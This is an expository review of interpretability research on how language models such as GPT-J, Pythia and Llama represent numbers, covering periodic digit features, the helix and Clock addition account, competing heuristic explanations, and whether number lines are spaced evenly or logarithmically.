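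Fu and colleagues, who include all four researchers behind the GPT-2-XL study, later listed that study among those that had inferred too much from the waves alone. The criticism applies to the comparisons of embeddings across models, but much less to the filter experiments, which tested what the model does without the waves. In GPT-2-XL, at least, the embeddings contain both the waves and a last digit that a linear classifier can recover with over 99 percent accuracy.

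### What a model needs in order to learn the last digit

To find out what makes the last digit readable, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and changed one thing at a time. In some runs they limited how much text the model could use at once, and in others they changed the numbers. They then tested how well a linear classifier could read the last digit from the embeddings. Their scores, converted here to plain accuracy, compare with 10 percent for guessing:

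| Training condition | Last digit read correctly |
|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.9 percent |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 79.5 percent |
| Text in pieces of 64 tokens | 74.8 percent |
| At most two numbers visible together | 57.7 percent |
| Only one number visible at a time | 50.5 percent |
| Text in pieces of two tokens | 46.5 percent |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 35.9 percent |
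| Each number replaced at random | about 10 percent |

In the last condition, Fu and colleagues drew the replacements so that each number remained as common as before. The embeddings still contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but the last digit could no longer be read from them. How often each number occurs is therefore enough to produce the waves. To arrange numbers by last digit, a model also has to learn both which words and which other numbers each number appears with.

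The network's design also matters. The LSTM's embeddings had no readable last digit until Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to the previous one's output instead of replacing it. Accuracy then rose from chance to about 45 percent. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, had a smaller effect. The transformer reached 86.9 percent with Muon and 74.9 percent with the more common AdamW. For Mamba-2, another type of network, AdamW was slightly better.

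Fu and colleagues then trained transformers only on addition, and the results depended on the tokenizer. With numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, both optimizers produced the expected waves and a last digit that could be read almost perfectly. With numbers up to 999, where every number and every sum was a single token, the last digit stayed unreadable. The waves varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights. Only one of the two AdamW runs learned to solve new problems.

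The explanation lies in what the model has to predict. When a number consists of several tokens, each token of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the corresponding tokens of the two numbers. For 700 + 600, for instance, the model must write 300 in this position and put the extra thousand in the token before it. The answer wraps round at 1,000, so numbers that are far apart in size can require the same output. Remainders are useful for this, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. With a single token, 700 + 200 is just 900 and nothing ever wraps round. A model can then succeed by estimating size precisely, as Zhou and colleagues' network did when it learned addition from random weights.

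A further experiment used the same problems and changed only how the numbers were split into tokens. On sums of six-digit numbers, a model with three-digit tokens learned the waves and a readable last digit, while a model that received most of the numbers as single tokens learned neither.

The periods also depend on the number system. When Fu and colleagues wrote the addition problems in base 15, the model learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16 it learned none of the remainders they tested. They point out that 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, so a model can find the last digit by solving two smaller, independent problems. In base 10, whether a sum is odd and its remainder after division by 5 together determine its last digit. Since 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, it can't be split in this way, so the shortcut isn't available. This doesn't fully explain the result,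 because the last digit in base 16 still shows whether a number is odd or even, and the model didn't learn to distinguish the two.

Large models trained on ordinary text can also encode remainders that don't fit base 10. In the 300-million-parameter models, remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 were close to unreadable. But a linear classifier could read the remainder after division by 7 from the embeddings of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with about 87 percent accuracy, compared with 14 percent for guessing. A number's last digit gives no information about this remainder, so the embeddings must encode more than the number's rough size and last digit.

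## A line combined with circles in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

GPT-2-XL and Claude 3.5 Haiku both combine a rough size with a last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a single shape that can represent both, with a straight line for a number's size and several circles for its remainders. In GPT-J, this shape restores most of the effect that a number's hidden state has on the sum. The circles account for nearly all of that, and the line adds only about 5 percent. But 95 and 195 fall at the same points on the circles, so the line may matter more for the sum than for the two numbers being added.

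The study covers all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, gets 80.5 percent of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark did most of their detailed work on GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

### A straight line that breaks at 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark first analyzed GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the position along the first of these directions is close to a linear function of the number. PCA doesn't use the numbers' values, so this linear relationship can't come from the kind of overfitting that gives a probe with thousands of weights a high R². The relationship is also with the number itself, whereas Zhu and colleagues' probes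 predicted its logarithm.

The line doesn't continue past 99. When the analysis covers 0 to 360, the position along the first direction jumps at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different part of the space. They therefore limited their study to numbers below 100. Even in that range, the distance between two hidden states grows more slowly than the difference between the numbers, except among one-digit numbers, where it grows roughly linearly.

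The same hidden states contain waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. The period-2 wave shows up in an analysis of 360 numbers but not in one of 361, which Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge as a weakness of the method. Fu and colleagues showed that a strong wave doesn't guarantee that a model can use the corresponding remainder. The case for the circles therefore depends on the results of putting them back into the model.

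### Nine coordinates for one number

An ordinary helix goes round a circle while it rises along a line, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark's "generalized helix" has one line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. It approximates the hidden state of a number a as

h(a) ≈ C · B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine coordinates:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

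The matrix C turns these nine coordinates into a hidden state with 4,096 entries. For 36, the coordinates are

B(36) = [36, 1, 0, 0.31, 0.95, −0.81, −0.59, −0.64, 0.77]

The first entry is the position on the line. The next two place 36, like every even number, at 0 degrees on the period-2 circle. The remaining pairs place it at 72 degrees on the period-5 circle, 216 degrees on the period-10 circle and 129.6 degrees on the period-100 circle. The period-2 sine is 0 for every whole number, so only eight of the coordinates vary.

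The periods 2, 5 and 10 come from the waves in the hidden states. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10, so the circle with that period is to some extent an assumption. They added the line to represent size. In a post about the study, Kantamneni explains that it isn't obvious how a model could tell from waves alone which of two numbers is greater.

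The helix predicts the hidden state from the number, whereas a linear probe predicts the number from the state and can ignore almost everything else in it. To find C, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the states to 100 dimensions with PCA, used linear regression to predict the reduced states from the nine coordinates, and projected the result back to the full dimension. They could then replace a hidden state with the helix's prediction and test whether the model still added correctly.

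They also checked whether the largest circle is continuous. They fitted the period-100 version of the helix to all the numbers that don't end in 3 and then located 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93. The numbers ending in 3 landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

### How much the line contributes

In the patching experiment, GPT-J might receive 81 + 59 while the researchers replace the hidden state at 81 with the helix's version of the state for 36. If the helix contains what the model needs, the score for 95 should rise. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged this rise over 100 pairs of problems that the model normally gets right, and compared the helix with four alternatives:

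- the full hidden state, as in ordinary patching;
- the nine strongest PCA directions;
- the four circles without the line;
- a polynomial with the terms a, a², and so on up to a⁹.

They repeated the comparison for five other tasks. The table shows the average rise at each method's best layer, as a percentage of the rise with the full hidden state. Figures above 100 mean the replacement had a larger effect than the full hidden state.

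| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86 | 82 | 74 | 37 |
| a − 23 | 95 | 88 | 83 | 39 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 96 | 83 |
| a × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 85 | 62 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 113 | 114 | 102 | 90 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68 | 65 | 71 | 44 |

For addition, the correct answer's score rises by 8.34 with the full state, 7.21 with the helix and 6.83 with the circles alone. Including the line with the circles therefore adds 0.38, just under 5 percent of the full state's effect.

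This understates the importance of size, because removing the line leaves much of the size information in the period-100 circle. Between 0 and 99, the sine component of that circle is positive for the lower half of the numbers and negative for the upper half, and it alone accounts for about 61 percent of the variation in the number's value. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that, in GPT-J, the direction for this sine overlaps with the direction for the line, while the other components are mostly perpendicular to one another.

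The polynomial gives a better estimate of the effect of size without the fast circles. It includes a straight line and can closely follow a wave with period 100, but not waves with periods 2, 5 or 10. Its score of 3.09 is 37 percent of the full effect, so most of what GPT-J uses from the number must be in the fast circles or in something that accompanies them.

These results measure only how much a patch raises the model's score for the correct answer. If that answer is 95, a patch that conveyed only a rough size might do well by raising the scores for 94, 95 and 96 equally, without leading the model to write 95.

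The helix does better than PCA for addition, even though the nine PCA directions capture as much of the variation in the hidden states as any nine directions can. This suggests the helix captures what addition needs, not just what varies most. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. One fitted to 80 percent of the numbers still worked on the rest. Deleting the helix's directions from the hidden state hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole state.

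PCA did better than the helix on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The last result is surprising because the model only has to copy a. The helix achieves 68 percent of the full effect on that task, so the hidden state must contain something else that helps GPT-J reproduce a number. For division by 5, the polynomial does as well as the helix. The answer to that division changes only once every five numbers, so it depends more on the number's size and less on its last digit.

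### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, contrast it with a slide rule, which adds numbers by laying lengths end to end.

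For 36 + 59, the positions are:

| Component | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | size |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 |

Angles start again from 0 at 360 degrees. On the period-10 circle, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324, so their sum is at 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180, the angle for 5. Adding the angles therefore drops the ten from 6 + 9 = 15 without a separate step for carrying.

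A model can't rotate a point simply by adding two hidden states. That works for the line, where 36 plus 59 is 95, but adding the points for 6 and 9 on a circle doesn't give the point for their sum. The model needs products, as in the formula

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

For the last digits of 36 and 59, this is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. A matching formula gives the sine.

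A model needs more than one circle, for the same reason that GPT-2-XL needs both slow and fast waves. Beckmann and Queloz explain that Nanda and colleagues' small network combined five frequencies, and only the correct answer scored highly on all of them.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark assign the steps as follows:

1. The hidden states at the two number tokens hold a helix for each number.
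2. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with some help from attention, turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The main evidence comes from the last token, where at some layers a nine-component helix for the sum reproduces the hidden state's effect better than 27 PCA directions do. GPT-J's attention is divided into 448 units called heads, and 20 of them account for 84 percent of the combined effect of all 448. Eleven of the 20 carry the helices of the two numbers being added, five carry the helix of the sum, and four carry all three.

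Around layer 19, the inputs to the MLP neurons also shift from depending mainly on the two separate numbers to depending mainly on their sum. With only 1 percent of the neurons intact and the rest held at their average activity, GPT-J solved 80 percent of the problems. Replacing the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves and lines preserved about 75 percent of that performance.

The line matters more for representing the sum than for representing the numbers being added. The four circles are enough to identify any number from 0 to 99, which may be one reason the line adds so little to the patching scores. But the sums go up to 198, and all four circles return to the same position after 100, so only the line distinguishes 95 from 195, unless the model also has a circle with a longer period. It may have one, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the effects of many important neurons on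 the answer scores repeat every 200 numbers.

### Adding along the line alone

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that models use circles for addition, even though it is a linear operation, because the line isn't precise enough. To test this, they took the hidden states of the numbers from 0 to 99 after GPT-J's first layer, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and fitted a line with an R² of 0.997. They then simulated adding two numbers by adding the numbers' positions on this line. They counted the result as correct if it was closer to the position of the true sum than to that of any other number.

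For sums below 100, this method got less than 20 percent right, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J.

The R² of 0.997 explains the low accuracy. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so the typical error in each position is about 1.6. Adding two positions gives a typical error of about 2.2. The sum rounds to the right whole number only if the error is below 0.5, which happens about 18 percent of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. Getting 80 percent right would require an R² of about 0.9999.

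Circles tolerate errors of this kind much better, for the reason that Levy and Geva give for storing digits separately.

The simulation shows that GPT-J can't be adding exactly with this line as read at this layer, but not that lines in general are too imprecise. Later layers could sharpen the positions, and Zhou and colleagues' network, which learned addition starting from random weights, got 94 percent of its sums right without fast waves. GPT-J learned from ordinary text, which may never have required that precision.

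GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that its weakness is in representing the size of a number. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent are 10 too low and 27.9 percent are 10 too high. The numbers 85, 95 and 105 have the same position on each of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the model has to use the line and the circle with the longest period to tell them apart.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether missed carries cause these errors. If they did, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but the difference was not significant. They conclude that missed carries are not the cause, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule them out. They suspect that the later layers decode the helix of the sum incorrectly. The final scores also tend to be biased towards smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often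 too low than too high.

### What the Clock account leaves open

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the most important step, in which the MLPs turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum. They show that the first two helices reach the last token and that the helix for the sum appears a few layers later. They suspect that the MLPs use the formula for adding angles, but a lookup table that listed the correct helix for every pair of numbers would fit the same evidence. Even one-layer transformers can learn more than one method for addition with remainders. Researchers have found an alternative to the Clock, called the Pizza algorithm, in some of them.

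In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix works well for the individual numbers, but the helix for the sum explains the last token less well than in GPT-J or Pythia, even though Llama is by far the most accurate of the three at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the hidden state, allow other methods. They think models probably combine several algorithms.

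The most direct challenge comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied some of the same models. It argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely. The paper tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

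In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, in the second half of the network were enough for correct answers. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. The researchers listed such patterns and used a program to match neurons to them, requiring an overlap of more than 60 percent. This classified 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

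They then switched off all the neurons that matched one pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on problems to which the pattern applied, and by less on other problems. When they instead switched off neurons from several patterns that applied to a given problem, accuracy fell much further.

When Llama got a problem wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer less total support than when it got a problem right. The initial hypothesis was that too few rules applied to the problems it failed, but on average those problems had more matching neurons.

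*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which also studies Llama 3 8B, presents the Clock and the bag of heuristics as opposing answers to whether models calculate or match patterns. The disagreement is partly about how to describe what neurons do. Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron that responds to even numbers a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the period-2 circle. Similarly, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be responding to a section of the line. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

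The accounts differ on whether the neurons work together. In the Clock algorithm, they jointly produce a point on each circle, while in a bag of heuristics each neuron supports certain answers independently. Both may happen in the same model. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that language models typically reach an answer through many mechanisms that run in parallel and vary in reliability, and that different combinations of them can be enough for the same task.

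### Base-10 addition with months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies a group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that do work together. To answer a question such as "What is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not move six steps round a circle, even though language models place the months on one.

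Feucht and colleagues tested months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums. For each task, they searched the last token's hidden state for a set of at most 16 directions that controlled one part of the problem. Replacing the state along these directions with values from another prompt should change only that part. Before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace the month or the number of months separately. After that MLP, this worked much less well, but they could replace the answer. A circle for the resulting month appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, so the model can't have used it for the addition.

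They then copied the values along the answer's directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and Llama tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction, from a question about six months after August into an ordinary sum, made Llama write 14. Results of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they led to different numbers in the sum, so the model had evidently not yet converted them to months.

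This also helps to explain Llama's mistakes. It answered every month question correctly if the result stayed within the year, but only 55 percent of those that went past December. For the questions it got wrong, moving the hidden state into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total (30 for twenty months after October, for instance) in 63 percent of cases. So Llama often adds correctly but fails to convert the total to a month.

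Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in that layer's MLP. Feucht and colleagues compared the model's normal accuracy with its accuracy when they switched off either these neurons or all the others in the same MLP. For the calendar and clock questions, the figures below cover steps of up to one full cycle:

| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | All others off |
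|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 percent | 24.1 percent | 86.4 percent |
| Months | 81.3 percent | 36.8 percent | 77.8 percent |
| Weekdays | 91.8 percent | 40.8 percent | 89.8 percent |
| Hours | 93.1 percent | 50.7 percent | 80.6 percent |

This doesn't contradict the much larger number of neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study, because Feucht and colleagues left the other layers intact.

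The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group adds vectors to the hidden state, and their sum points to roughly the right position on the circle with that period. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the study, describes this as solving several small problems at once. For 6 + 8, the answer, 14, is at 0 on the period-2 circle and at 4 on both the period-5 and period-10 circles. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to the numbers just above and below the correct answer.

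These findings support part of the Clock account and refine it. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, as Nikankin and colleagues found, but their outputs combine into positions on circles. The gated MLPs that seemed to be a problem for the Clock may help, since they can perform the multiplication that adding angles requires. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons had one weighted sum that depended mainly on the starting time and another that depended mainly on the number of hours. In ordinary addition, however, both sums in every neuron mixed the two numbers, so the hours result doesn't show that Llama uses the angle formula for ordinary addition.

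Feucht and colleagues tested whether the circles affect the answer by fitting probes for them on ordinary sums, then using the probes to steer answers on the other tasks. Setting the circles to 6 should make Llama answer June whatever the question. This worked on average, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and it largely failed for some questions, such as three months after January. Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete.

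The results for weekdays were less consistent. When the researchers moved results between weekday questions and ordinary sums, the numbers matched only if Monday counted as 5. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They write that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

Feucht and colleagues fitted probes only for waves with periods of up to 150 and didn't look for a line, so their experiments don't establish the claim in Goodfire's summary that language models have no internal ruler with numbers along a straight line. They think their 28 neurons probably leave out some with long periods, since without the rest of the MLP, most of the additional mistakes occurred when both numbers were large.

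One result from Feucht and colleagues suggests that the line is only a small part of what the tasks share. When they moved the result of a month question into an ordinary sum, Llama sometimes wrote 114 instead of 14. The two numbers have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100, so we would expect this mistake if only the circles moved across. They suggest that working with months doesn't require the model to represent hundreds. Alternatively, the unchanged part of the hidden state may still have indicated a total above 100, which about half of their sums had.

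## Whether numbers are spaced evenly or logarithmically

The line in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix rises by the same amount with every number, whereas the number direction in Zhu and colleagues' experiments follows the logarithm. The number 36 lies halfway between 1 and 71 on an evenly spaced line, but halfway between 1 and 1,296 on a logarithmic one. Measurements over several orders of magnitude mostly fit logarithmic spacing better, but the researchers' choice of numbers makes it hard to separate a number's size from the way it is written. That choice would also have hidden most circles, so these results aren't evidence against them.

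### A dispute over the word "linear"

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies are described. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) cites Zhu and colleagues for the common assumption that models space numbers evenly, and Cacioli presents the two studies as reaching opposite conclusions. But Zhu and colleagues had their probes predict the base-2 logarithm of the number in every experiment, so their result fits a logarithmic axis at least as well as an even one.

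The probe results rule out one version of even spacing, in which the hidden states hold a number's plain value along one direction and no other information about it. In that case, for numbers of two to ten digits, a linear formula based on the value would predict the logarithm with an R² of only about 0.3, because most of the numbers would crowd together at the bottom of the line. The probes for the input numbers reached an R² of about 0.97 or more.

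This doesn't establish logarithmic spacing, since the digit count alone gives an R² of 0.990. A hidden state could also hold both x and log x in separate entries, so a successful probe for either wouldn't show how far apart the model places 36 and 37.

### Adding on a logarithmic axis

The spacing matters for addition because a model could add two numbers by adding their positions on an evenly spaced axis, but doing the same on a logarithmic axis would multiply them. For example, the base-2 logarithmic positions of 36 and 59 are 5.17 and 5.88, which add up to 11.05, the position of 2,124. The correct sum, 95, is at 6.57.

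To add correctly on such an axis, a model would need

log₂(a + b) = log₂ a + log₂(1 + b/a)

On a base-2 logarithmic scale, adding 59 to 36 is a step of 1.40, from 5.17 to 6.57, while adding 59 to 900 is a step of only 0.09. No fixed vector could therefore represent "add 59", and the model would have to compute the ratio of the two numbers to get the size of the step.

A logarithmic axis also makes larger numbers harder to tell apart. The gap between 5 and 6 is 0.26, but the gap between 95 and 96 is 0.015. A model that could read positions to within 0.05 would distinguish the first pair but not the second. Such an axis therefore suits judgements of rough size much better than exact sums. If models space numbers logarithmically, they probably get exact answers by other means, such as digits or circles, and use the axis for an estimate at most.

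### Groups of numbers around powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues measured the spacing in six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used the numbers from 1 to 20 and groups of 40 numbers around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Each prompt gave three examples of copying before the number being tested, as in "12=12, 1003=1003, 95=95, 104=". They took the hidden state at the last equals sign and kept only the numbers that the model then copied correctly.

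They reduced each hidden state to one coordinate in two ways. One was PCA, which doesn't use the numbers' values. The other, partial least squares, is supervised, which means that it looks for a direction that varies along with a target, in this case the plain number. For each coordinate, they measured:

- the rank correlation with the number, which is 1 if the coordinate puts all the numbers in the right order;
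- a scaling index β, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows from one power of ten to the next.

With even spacing, the gaps between groups near 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are about 90, 900 and 9,000, each ten times the last, so β is 10. With logarithmic spacing, the gaps are equal and β is 1. If β is below 1, the gaps shrink, and the compression is stronger than logarithmic. If β is between 1 and 10, the position grows as a power of the number. For example, a β of 2 corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.3.

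These are the results at the layer where each coordinate explained the most:

| Model | Order of numbers (PCA) | β (PCA) | β (supervised) | Order of letter strings (PCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.57 |
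| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.56 |

In five of the six models, PCA puts the numbers almost perfectly in order, with β between 0.54 and 1.33. The highest β corresponds to a power of only 0.12, which is much closer to logarithmic spacing than to even spacing. AlQuabeh and colleagues nevertheless describe the models with higher β as closer to even spacing.

Llama 3.1 8B is the exception. Its main direction barely orders the numbers, so its β has no clear meaning. The supervised coordinate orders them with a correlation of 0.93, so the states do encode the order, though not along the direction in which they vary most.

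The supervised β is higher in every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that a supervised projection pulls the spacing towards that of its target, so a linear probe can hide compression. A probe for the logarithm would presumably compress the spacing instead. Mistral's value of 14.87 would mean that the gaps grow even faster than the numbers, but with a standard deviation of 8.28 it is too uncertain to interpret.

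AlQuabeh and colleagues checked whether the models were only responding to length by replacing the numbers with random letter strings with the same token lengths. They gave each string a nominal value by treating its letters as digits in base 26, so longer strings count as larger. One PCA direction explained more of the variation for numbers (31 to 60 percent) than for letter strings (16 to 24 percent). The researchers take this as evidence that numbers, unlike letter strings, lie along a line.

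But letters also stayed in order in Pythia and Mistral, with correlations of 0.89. Pythia's β was 0.53 for letters and 0.54 for numbers, so its compression of numbers can't be evidence about numerical value.

The choice of groups makes it hard to rule out that the models encode only the number of digits. Each group straddles a power of ten, so the average digit count rises from about 1.5 to 2.5 to 3.5. A hidden state that encoded only the digit count would give a β of about 1, the same as a logarithmic number line. With three to five groups, it would also order the numbers with a correlation of about 0.95 to 0.98, so the high correlations in the table are no better than digit count alone would produce. Testing the order of numbers of equal length within each group would have shown whether the models encode more than digit count.

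### Distances between 26 numbers

Cacioli's main test compares distances between hidden states without projecting them onto a line. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 30 is a quantity", and averaged the hidden states for each number. Cacioli then measured the distance between the averages for each of the 325 pairs of numbers and compared these distances with those expected under even and logarithmic spacing. If the spacing is even, 100 and 1,000 should be a hundred times as far apart as 1 and 10, and if it is logarithmic, the two pairs should be equally far apart.

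In the best-fitting layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic spacing and 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing. The logarithmic prediction also fit better at all 16 layers in the second half of both Llama and Mistral 7B, with either distance measure Cacioli used. It fit better in Qwen 2.5 7B too, but less closely, with correlations of up to 0.79 in most of the layers tested.

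Rank correlation is a good choice here because it depends only on which pairs of numbers are further apart. If a model placed numbers evenly along a bent path, the distance between two numbers would grow ever more slowly as their difference increased, and a plot of those distances could be mistaken for a logarithm. The order of the distances would still match the prediction for even spacing, but in Cacioli's data it does not.

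The length of the numbers is also less of a problem in Cacioli's study than in AlQuabeh and colleagues' study. Log-magnitude explained several times as much of the variation in distances as digit count did. In Llama, 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens, and Cacioli found that tokenization made almost no difference to the fit.

The way the numbers are written is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) argue that models blend a number's value with its similarity to other numbers as a string of characters. Cacioli considers the controls for digit count, tokenization and word frequency an adequate answer, but none of them measures string similarity directly. Above 10, all of Cacioli's numbers except 15 end in 0. The pairs 2 and 3, 20 and 30, and 200 and 300 each differ by one character,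 and all three pairs are the same distance apart on a logarithmic scale. Each step from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 adds one zero and also covers the same logarithmic distance. String similarity can't explain everything, since 20 is one character away from both 30 and 90, but it resembles logarithmic distance more closely for round numbers than it would for numbers such as 37 or 862.

The choice of round numbers also hides periodic patterns. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 10, 20, 30, 100 and 1,000 all fall at the same point. Cacioli had planned to look for periodic patterns if the simple spacing models explained less than 20 percent of the variation in distances. The models always explained at least 68 percent, so Cacioli never ran the test. A good fit to a logarithm doesn't rule out periodic patterns, and with these numbers the test could have detected few of the ones that other researchers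 had found.

Cacioli also estimated the amount of compression by fitting distances to differences between powers of the two numbers. An exponent of 1 means even spacing, and an exponent approaching 0 means logarithmic spacing. The fitted exponent was about 0.01 in every model. Such close agreement may mean that the fitting procedure stopped at its lowest permitted value, in which case the true compression could be stronger, as it seems to be in three of AlQuabeh and colleagues' models.

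The nearly even line that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J for the numbers from 0 to 99 is harder to reconcile with logarithmic spacing. AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that studies reporting even spacing looked at short ranges, over which a logarithm looks straight. A logarithm does look nearly straight from 900 to 1,000, but not from 1 to 99, where half of a logarithmic axis would lie below 10. The difference may come from the model, the layer, the prompt, or measuring one direction instead of the whole hidden state. GPT-J's line breaks at 100, so even spacing among the two-digit numbers could coexist with compression over a wider range.

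### Steering in early and late layers

To test whether the models use this geometry, Cacioli also pushed hidden states along the direction of a linear probe for the logarithm. The probe fits the 26 numbers perfectly at every layer, so its fit couldn't be used to choose which layer to steer. Many other directions would also have fitted equally well. Cacioli checked that the main PCA direction had a correlation above 0.80 with the logarithm, and then tried several layers.

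The task was to pick the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern in the distances is weak, the push changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the pattern is strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random push. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones the model uses to compare quantities.

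The contrast is much weaker in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22. Timing could also explain the result in Llama. In Yan's addition experiments with Llama 3 8B, the last token no longer needed information from the other positions after about layer 17. If comparison works similarly, a push at the number's position in layer 23 would come too late to affect the answer, regardless of how the model encoded the number.

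Cacioli cites Zhu and colleagues in support because they had described some encoded values as remembered but not used. However, they were referring to copies of a number at later words in the prompt, not to late layers. The steering results therefore suggest that a direction for size can influence Llama's answers, but they don't show that the model needs logarithmic spacing. The steering experiments also did not test addition, which would require different prompts.

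### Number frequencies as a possible cause

Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n to the power −0.77. The proposed explanation for the spacing comes from efficient coding, a neuroscience theory that a system with limited capacity should devote more of it to common inputs.

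In the simplest version, the gap between n and n + 1 is proportional to how often n occurs. If frequency fell exactly as 1/n, the position of n would be proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like the logarithm of n. With the measured exponent of −0.77, the position would grow as n to the power 0.23. On AlQuabeh and colleagues' index, that is a β of about 1.7, which is less compression than they measured with PCA in any of their models. Cacioli argues that the theory still gives approximately logarithmic spacing for exponents of this size, but in this simple form, frequency alone predicts too little compression.

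In a further control, Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency. The distances between the nouns reflected their meanings and showed no comparable gradient, so frequency alone doesn't arrange words along a scale. The model must also learn that numbers have an order from the way people use them, and frequency might then affect how far apart the numbers are in each part of the scale.

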